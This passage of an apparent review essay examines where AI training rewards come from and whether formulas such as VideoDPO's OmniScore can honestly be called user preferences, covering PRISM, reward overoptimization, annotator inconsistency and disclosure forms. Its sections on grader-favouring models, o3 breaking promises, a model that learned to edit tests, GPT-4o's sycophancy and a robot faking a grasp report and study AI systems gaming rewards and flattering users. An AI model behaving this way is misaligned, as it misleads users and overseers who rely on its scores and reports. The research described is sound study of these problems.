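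The ranking depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Among participants from Asia, a Llama model ranked seven places lower than it did overall, and among those from Africa, a Mistral model ranked seven places higher. Some of this movement is probably chance, because even rankings from 100 people were noisy. In another test, the researchers used the ratings of 100 white Americans to choose one model for everyone. That model tended to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen using the ratings of 100 representative Americans, but it suited non-white participants less well.

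People even disagreed about how important it is for a model to share their values. Their ratings averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, with answers spread widely on both sides. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89.

A formula records none of these differences. It gives each pair of answers one winner, so the data don't show that anyone would have picked the other. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several reward functions instead of one. If 70 percent of annotators prefer answer A, 70 percent of the reward functions should rank it higher. With a single formula, that share is always 0 or 100 percent, so it can match the annotators' split only when they are unanimous. A developer could write ten formulas with different weights, but the split among them would be a guess until someone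 compared it with people's votes.

Many human datasets lose the disagreement too, because developers reduce the votes to a majority label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing each annotator's label instead. That may not be enough, since *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can train a model towards one of several acceptable answers. Still, a team that asked people instead of using a formula has individual votes it can publish later.

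### Faults that nobody thought to measure

People can object to faults that a reward formula ignores, such as the ant robot's flipping over.

Kirk and colleagues let participants raise such objections by asking them, after each conversation, what was good, bad or missing. The replies averaged 29 words. The researchers also tried to explain the ratings by comparing answers from a model called Command with answers from two versions of GPT-4, listing likely reasons for the differences, and testing the list on all the models. Ratings tended to be higher for answers that were longer, used numbered lists or closed with a question, and lower for answers that contained line breaks, refusals or phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

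Together, these features explained only 6 percent of the variation in ratings. Much of the rest is noise or comes from differences among people, topics and models, so not all of it is quality the researchers overlooked. But a formula built from this sensible list would have predicted the ratings poorly.

Surveying people's priorities and turning them into weights doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared how much 1,396 PRISM participants said they cared about seven qualities with how they rated 29,347 answers. The stated priorities were related to the qualities people perceived in the answers but revealed little about which concrete features raised the ratings. Written comments were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more.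 Length might matter more elsewhere, because PRISM's models were told to stay within 50 words.

A designer can use people's comments to find a criterion missing from a formula and add it to the next version, but only if somebody has asked for comments.

### A score that keeps rising

The harder developers optimize a score, the more they need a check that played no part in the optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed why in an experiment at OpenAI. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on people's comparisons and called its output the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used 90 percent of the labels to train smaller reward models, which they called proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers for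 a proxy's score and tracked both scores.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. In the simpler of two methods, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best one. The gold score then follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of 0.74. Picking the best of 150 gives the maximum, 1.00, and picking the best of 22,000 lowers it to 0.75, although the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, but the gold score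 still rises and then falls.

Noise explains part of the shortfall. If half the variation in the proxy score is error unrelated to quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will typically be only 1 point above average on the gold score. Noise slows the gains but doesn't reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra words stop helping.

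Larger proxy models and more labels reduced the problem. RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

No person judged the optimized answers. The gold score also came from a model, which the researchers used because human labels were too expensive. They call the set-up synthetic and acknowledge that it doesn't capture a further gap between the labels and what people want. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a learned score can diverge from the source of its labels, but weaker evidence of when people would notice a decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold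 score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), cautious scoring and combining several reward models can reduce the damage.

When a formula is used directly as the reward, no proxy has to imitate it, so the gap that Gao and colleagues measured disappears. The remaining risk is the gap between the formula and what people prefer, which they did not measure. A team that trains on a formula and then reports the same formula's score has a rising proxy curve and no gold curve. VideoDPO's VBench results came close to this.

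Gao and colleagues also calculated what fresh labels would add during reinforcement learning. If developers collect labels and retrain the proxy in k rounds instead of one, the final gold score should rise by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which may not hold. If people supply the new labels, they can also react to behaviour that appeared only because of the training. Running the same formula again would apply the old criteria to the new answers.

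### Who can object to the weights?

The match between video and prompt counts for 1/25 of OmniScore. Someone who mainly wants videos to show what the prompt describes could reasonably argue that it should count for more. The developers would have to defend the weight if they presented it as their own decision. But if they present the resulting ranking as users' preferences, this person appears to have been outvoted by other users, even though users never voted.

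Kirk and colleagues write that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". They concede that participation remains thin even in PRISM, because people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits from it.

A vote may also not be enough to protect the people with most at stake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of annotators who mostly fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, so that a model trained on their majority labels will almost certainly cause harm. The paper suggests choosing annotators from among the people most exposed to a harm, and giving copyright holders a veto where a model might copy protected work.

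The case for this right to object is based more on fairness than on measured damage. Few users read machine-learning papers, but those who do can dispute a published formula, just as they can dispute a rubric. They can do so only if the paper states that the choices came from a formula.

### Models that side with the grader

Describing a grader's choices as users' preferences can also hide whether a model follows its grader or its users when the two conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they believe their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, rewards something that users or developers don't want.

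The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, graders rewarded loops and users preferred the compact style. Both copies then wrote code. If the model follows its grader, the compact style should be more common in the copy that learned that graders reward it. The documents had to cover users' preferences too, because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

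For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the compact style was 29 percentage points more common when graders rewarded it and users didn't than in the reverse case. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of this model on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. For that version, the difference was 83 points, according to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Similar training raised the difference for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 0 to 7 points.

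The researchers also tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between users and developers changed much less. In one test, the latest version broke an explicit promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned the reverse. The earliest version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

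These results come from mostly short programming tasks, and the finding about o3 comes from a single training run. The method is also imperfect, since a model the researchers deliberately trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, although less than before. Because the researchers invented the preferences of both graders and users, the experiment can't show how often real users and graders want different things.

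It does show that a model can distinguish its grader from its users and favor a higher score over what users want. If a developer treats that score as the only record of what users want, a model that disappoints users to raise its score will appear perfectly aligned with them. To detect the conflict, the developer needs separate evidence of what users want. This is also true when the grader is a reward model trained on human choices, though its score is at least based on people's answers.

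### Answers without a preference behind them

These arguments depend on people's answers being worth having. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this for many kinds of question in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a "non-attitude". One PRISM participant gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

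Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. In 14 others, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one participant gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Some of the swings may simply reflect the other answers on screen, since PRISM showed several together and a plain greeting can look worse beside a livelier one.

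The problem also affects judgements about safety. In a dataset called PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. One of them scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Overall, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between paired requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent.

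Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the prompts. They also write in their abstract that this filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but in their results 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that much. Even so, if nearly a fifth of the safety labels depend on which annotators remain, the labels are an unreliable standard for judging a formula.

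It is less clear that the filtered labels are better. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency makes labels too lenient. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict annotators. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that annotators' backgrounds and personalities were weak predictors of inconsistency, so developers can't simply recruit a more reliable type of person.

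Consistency doesn't prove that a preference exists, since OmniScore would pass a repeat test perfectly without representing anyone's view. Ghafouri and colleagues think people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They don't recommend abandoning human feedback, but they want developers to check for stability by repeating some of the questions.

### When users approve of a worse chatbot

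Genuine approval from users can mislead developers too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

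Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its first explanation, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It added that no single default personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

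The episode is better evidence against relying on quick ratings than against asking people at all. Someone can give one flattering reply a thumbs-up and still object to a month of flattery. The testers who sensed a problem had noticed something no metric covered. After the release, user feedback also helped OpenAI recognize the problem within two days.

People can also reward behavior that only looks successful. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A sensor in the hand would have detected a real grip more reliably than a person watching a video.

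### Standards instead of preferences

Annotators often don't report their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask annotators whether an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The resulting judgements are evidence about a standard the developer chose, even though papers describe the method as alignment with human preferences.

The number of annotators can also be small. *MixDPO* (2026) lists about 115 for Anthropic's HH dataset and 3,196 for a newer dataset, Community Alignment. When a small group applies a company's criteria, the labels may resemble an expert's rubric more than the phrase "human preferences" suggests.

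Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and circumstances, so preferences change with experience, and people with few options may learn to want less. An assistant that aims only to satisfy current preferences has no basis for choosing between what someone wants now and what they would want on reflection. It might even manipulate the person's preferences.

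Adding up many people's preferences doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. That result wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should generate those stories.

They propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help agree on those standards. For narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, they accept a single numerical reward, because people can often decide how much comfort to give up to save time.

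On this view, a carefully written rubric could be a better target than thousands of clicks. But the argument doesn't support designers who consulted nobody, since the standards are supposed to come from agreement among the people affected. Developers would still have to ask people, but earlier, when choosing the criteria. Those answers might be as unstable as some of the ratings in PRISM, and agreement among so many people would be hard to reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive case.

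Even if they are right, a metric can be a better reward than people's votes without measuring what people prefer. Suppose OpenAI had replaced the thumbs ratings with a formula that penalized flattery. The formula might well have produced a better chatbot, but it would have been wrong to call its ranking the users' preference, because the users in the trial seemed to like the flattering version.

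## What should a paper say about where its reward came from?

Readers can't tell whether a ranking came from people or from a formula unless the researchers say which, and many disclose little even when people did the judging. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 well-cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79 percent didn't define or describe values, 82 percent used preferences as a substitute for them, and 91 percent didn't name a specific group whose values the model should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who rated outputs, which was usually below 100.

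These figures depend on how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started from four famous papers, including Christiano and colleagues' experiments with human preferences, found 576 papers that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central topic. All four starting papers involve learning from people's comparisons, so the search was bound to find many papers that treat values as preferences. Some of the 94 are theoretical and had no raters to count.

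The figures about raters are the least reliable. Two reviewers read each paper, and they gave the same answer to the question about the number of raters only 63.7 percent of the time. Their kappa on that question was 0.056, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between reviewers at around 85 percent, but the 15 questions in their table average about 70 percent.

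Smart and colleagues also report that 77 percent of the papers with human raters left out the number of raters. This doesn't fit with the 29 papers that gave it. If those 29 were the other 23 percent, about 126 papers would have had human raters, but the review covers only 94 papers in all. They may have counted the reviewers' answers, two per paper, instead of the papers. Many researchers may well leave out the number, but the 77 percent figure isn't reliable enough to quote.

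An older review, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), found much the same in 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. Only nine documented well who gave the feedback, for example with a demographic breakdown. Most relied on fewer than 100 people, and sometimes a few people gave most of the feedback, as in one Anthropic project where 20 people gave 80 percent of it. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did part of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts or judging the results.

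Kirk, Bean and colleagues also put rewards from some automated metrics under the heading "Indirect Human Feedback", because people chose the metrics. They say clearly that people contribute little in such cases. But OmniScore counts as human feedback by this definition too, so even a careful review can make a formula's score sound like a person's judgment.

Companies that develop language models now disclose less than they did. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents on six families of models for answers to ten questions, including who chose the goals of training, how the company hired annotators and how it used their data, and graded how complete each answer was. Only early documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, mostly from 2022 and 2023, had detailed answers, and later ones contained much less. Chalkidis says the documents on GPT-5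 and Claude 4 don't explain how the companies used data from people, if they used any. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, since Chalkidis also notes that the Claude 4 document mentions hired data workers.

Trade secrecy is one explanation for the decline. Chalkidis suggests three others: companies now write mostly about new abilities, may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and rely more on labels from models. If the last explanation is right, companies stopped describing the source of their labels just as that source was changing. The survey is one person's reading and leaves out DeepSeek and OLMo, whose developers have described their preference data in some detail.

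### Who InstructGPT was aligned to

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of plain disclosure. In it, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to any broader notion of human values.

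"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" describes each group whose choices affected the reward. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, ranked the model's outputs. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and many of these customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

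These details also help explain the model's behaviour. InstructGPT hedged too much and sometimes answered a simple question by saying it had no single answer. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility. A reader who knew only that InstructGPT matched "human preferences" might have concluded that people like hedging.

Chalkidis also points out that the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore choose one answer during training and the other in the evaluation without any change of taste.

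A paper can be this open without a large team of annotators. DeepSeek-R1's developers could have written that their helpfulness reward captured DeepSeek-V3's choices rather than human preferences. But InstructGPT's example didn't become common practice. Smart and colleagues started from four papers, including InstructGPT's, so many of the researchers in their sample had cited it, yet very few named a group in the same way.

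### Forms that answer part of the question

Researchers already have several standard forms for describing data and models. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which records why someone made a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. One of its questions is whether people reported the data directly or someone derived them from other data. An honest datasheet for VideoDPO's pairs would show that software ranked the videos, but the standard form has no question about who set the weights in the software's formula.

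Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card a year later. It describes a trained model's intended uses and test results. Its metrics section covers the metrics used to test the model, not the reward used to train it. CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, has the most detailed questions about annotators, including how the researchers chose and paid them and handled their disagreements. Most of these questions don't apply to a project that had no annotators.

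Even a complete record of who took part may not show what difference they made. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) argues that documenting data and models doesn't by itself let anyone trace a person's contribution to a specific change in a system. It proposes a permanent, auditable log that links contributions to changes. Such a log would suit a public body that consults citizens, but it is more than a research paper needs.

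The most relevant form is the Reward Report. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for systems whose behaviour changes as they learn from use. The team includes all three authors of the history of RLHF that traced how costs, rewards and preferences merged. A Reward Report has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, and when this reward was in use.
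2. Optimization intent: the goal, the metrics in the reward, why the designers chose them and where they came from.
3. Institutional interface: whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
4. Implementation: how the designers built the reward and measured its components.
5. Evaluation: how they tested the system, and how far the tests apply to real use.
6. System maintenance: when they will review the report, with a log of changes.

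The implementation section includes the most important question about a composite score, which is whether the designers scaled several terms into one and how they chose the scaling. For OmniScore, the answer would be that Liu and colleagues adapted the weights from VBench, apparently without asking viewers about the trade-off.

However, the form has no direct question about how often people agree with the reward's individual choices. It is also long, and its questions about appeals and future reviews make little sense for an experimental model that may never have a user. There is little evidence of its use. Gilbert and colleagues published four worked examples, on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. They wrote these themselves, with help from Meta's designers on the BlenderBot 3 example.

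Gilbert later wrote a critique of Reward Reports with Mehta and Rogers, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023). They consider Reward Reports better than model cards, which describe one model at one moment and would explain little about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with many interacting parts. But they criticize Reward Reports for not tracking a system's performance over time, and suggest adding standard benchmarks and a way to collect users' complaints. These additions may be right for a product with millions of users, but they would make a Reward Report even less practical for a paper.

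### The box marked "not applicable"

Most machine-learning researchers encounter documentation requirements through conference checklists. On the NeurIPS checklist, researchers who used crowdsourcing or human subjects report whether their paper includes the full instructions given to participants and details of their pay. Researchers who involved no people answer "N/A".

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) gives this answer, as does *R^2E* (2026), a paper on designing reward functions automatically. *Focal Reward* (2026), which introduces a new way to compute a reward from rubrics, answers "N/A" to another question, on whether the researchers documented their new assets, because they had released no dataset, code or model.

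All three papers followed the rules, and the answers don't suggest that anyone was hiding anything. But under those rules, a team that pays ten annotators has to account for their instructions and wages, while a team that replaces them with a formula can skip the question, even if both claim to have matched human preferences. The checklist for Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences has the same gap, because researchers who used no annotators skip the section on annotators' instructions, recruitment, pay and backgrounds.

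Two other NeurIPS questions help a little. The first is whether the claims in the abstract match the paper's contributions. A reviewer who thought to apply it could catch a misleading use of "preference". The second, added in 2025, is whether the paper describes any language model that forms an important or unusual part of the method. That covers a judge model but not OmniScore's weighted sum. A single follow-up for papers that answer "N/A" would cover most of what the existing questions miss: if the paper refers to human or user preferences, who or what made the comparisons?

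### What European regulators can see

The EU AI Act has a requirement that sounds more direct. Its *Annex XI* (2024) lists what providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, must include in their technical documentation, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

The public doesn't have access to this documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep it and, since 2 August 2025, give it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Companies that build products on a model receive the information listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, which doesn't include what the model is designed to optimize for. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless their models pose a systemic risk, and the Act doesn't cover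 models made solely for scientific research. These requirements would therefore rarely apply to a paper like *VideoDPO*.

The transparency chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) commits companies that sign the Code to keeping their documentation up to date. The Code's documentation form, in a copy published by the compliance company Dastra, has a field for the stages of training, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for. Signatories must keep old versions for at least ten years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. An investigator could therefore check what a company had written about a model before a problem came to light.

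A company could fill in the field with "helpfulness and safety" without saying who or what judged helpfulness, and the AI Office would have to ask. The Code also calls for a description of how certain models should behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this covers the principles a model should follow and which take priority when they conflict. That description is useful, but it covers the developer's intentions, and a company can sincerely want honest answers and still train its model with a judge that gives higher scores to confident ones.

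### Five questions about a reward

None of these forms covers everything a reader needs, but together they suggest a short statement of reward provenance that would fit in half a page:

1. What produced the ranking?
2. Who chose the criteria and the weights?
3. What human data did the ranking depend on, and how old are they?
4. How often did people agree with the ranking on individual items?
5. What claim does this evidence support?

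The third question is needed because human judgement can enter a formula indirectly. OmniScore's rating of image quality comes from a model trained on a dataset called SPAQ. *Consumer Image Quality Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks for Spatial Pooling* (2021) reports that SPAQ, published in 2020, contains 11,125 smartphone photographs that people rated in a laboratory. Photographs can be blurred or too dark, but they don't contain generation errors like the misshapen vase that Liu and colleagues show in one video. A model trained on old ratings of photographs may therefore miss faults that viewers of AI-generated videos would notice at once.

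The fourth question is about individual items because a score can rank whole systems correctly and still get the winners of single pairs wrong. The answer should count ties separately and include how often people agreed with one another.

For *VideoDPO*, the answers would be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What produced the ranking? | Software. OmniScore rated four videos per prompt, and the highest and lowest scores decided the pair. |
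| Who chose the criteria and the weights? | The researchers, who adapted them from VBench. Six visual measurements have a weight of 4, and the match to the text has a weight of 1. |
| What human data did the ranking depend on? | Ratings of smartphone photographs from 2020, and ratings of pictures behind an aesthetic predictor from 2022. People also wrote the prompts. |
| How often did people agree on individual pairs? | Not measured. |
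| What claim does this support? | Training raised automatic scores. Whether viewers prefer the new videos is unknown. |

Liu and colleagues had already published almost everything in the table, but they did not say plainly what these facts mean for the phrase "user preferences".

The second answer could include more detail, because the weights weren't the only choice that affected the balance between looks and accuracy. Liu and colleagues found only low correlations between OmniScore's measurements, and rightly take this as a reason to combine them. But low correlations also mean that the measurements often favour different videos, so the weights will often decide which video scores higher.

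Another choice was α, the setting that controls how much extra weight unusual pairs get in training. VideoCrafter2's VBench total after training was 81.93 with α at either 1 or 2. The higher setting gave a better semantic score (79.59 against 77.38) but a worse quality score (82.52 against 83.07). Because the totals were equal, the researchers had to decide which result was better. They marked 1 as their setting in the results table, but their description of the training gives α as 0.72. A short statement would be a natural place to record such a choice, and writing one might have exposed the mismatch.

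In their abstract, Liu and colleagues write that generated videos often "deviate from user preferences" and present their method as a fix. An accurate claim would sound less impressive but still report the whole technical achievement: "We trained three video generators on pairs ranked by our weighted sum of seven automatic measurements, which raised their VBench totals by 0.5 to 1.5 points. We did not test whether viewers preferred the results."

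### Cost and secrecy

Four of the five answers take almost no effort, since researchers know how they built their own reward. Only the agreement figure needs new data, and a small test would be enough. Three viewers could each judge the same 400 pairs, picked at random from the training set. At a minute per comparison, this would take 20 hours in total, or $300 at $15 an hour. If the viewers' majority verdict matched the formula on 70 percent of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a useful formula from random guessing.

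Such a test would check only the labels. A team that wanted to claim users prefer the trained model would also have to show people its outputs next to the untrained model's. Teams that can't run either test could still answer "not measured" and word their claims accordingly.

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection for companies, because their prompts, weights and annotator instructions may have commercial value. But a company can disclose that a language model ranked its pairs without publishing any of these, and some have. Meta acknowledged that models had generated most of the data it used to refine Llama 3 after initial training, and DeepSeek described how DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs for R1. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can write "not disclosed". Even if secrecy justifies leaving out the source of a ranking, it doesn't justify calling the ranking a human preference.

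Leaving out where a reward came from can also hide the work of people who did take part. Chalkidis cites several reports by journalists since 2023 that companies had outsourced the labelling of training data, mainly to workers in poorer countries, and found no acknowledgement of this work in the companies' documents. Stating the source of the reward would give those workers some credit and would also show when no such workers were involved.

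### Would a form change anything?

People can fill out any form without giving useful information. Mehta and colleagues describe a Canadian assessment of automated decision systems that begins with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, and leaves no room to explain the answers. They think it may work mainly as a rubber stamp. Written answers can also be uninformative. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in short texts, but two scholars who read part of the filing on the "hot search" list of Weibo, a Chinese social network, concluded that an outsider could have guessed its contents.

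Documentation can help excuse harm. Since 1970, American agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before major projects. Mehta and colleagues argue that these statements often became justifications for a project's effects instead of a way to hold anyone responsible. A provenance statement could likewise become an excuse if researchers treated a completed form as permission to write "human preferences" in the title.

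Reviewers can partly guard against this by comparing the answers to the five questions with the abstract. If the abstract claims alignment with users and the fourth answer is "not measured", the conflict is obvious, and a vague answer would look evasive beside other papers' percentages. This works only if the statement is mandatory, because the researchers with the weakest evidence have the most reason to leave it out.

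The hardest objection to answer is that there is little evidence that documentation changes what people do. Mehta and colleagues rely on history and case studies, and they don't compare similar projects with and without a form. Some of the history is encouraging. American agencies had to reply to every public comment on an impact statement, and a 1976 study credited this rule with making their decisions more open. By 2020, a single project could attract about 59,000 comments. The benefit seems to have come more from the duty to reply than from the document. Conference authors already have to answer their reviewers, but a company that publishes a report on its own website has no such duty.

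Conferences could test whether the five questions change how researchers describe their work. NeurIPS, which ran randomized experiments on its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021, could add the questions to the checklist for a random half of submissions. Readers who didn't know which half a paper came from would then count how many abstracts claimed a match with human preferences without any data from people. If the counts were similar in both halves, the form would not be worth using for that purpose.
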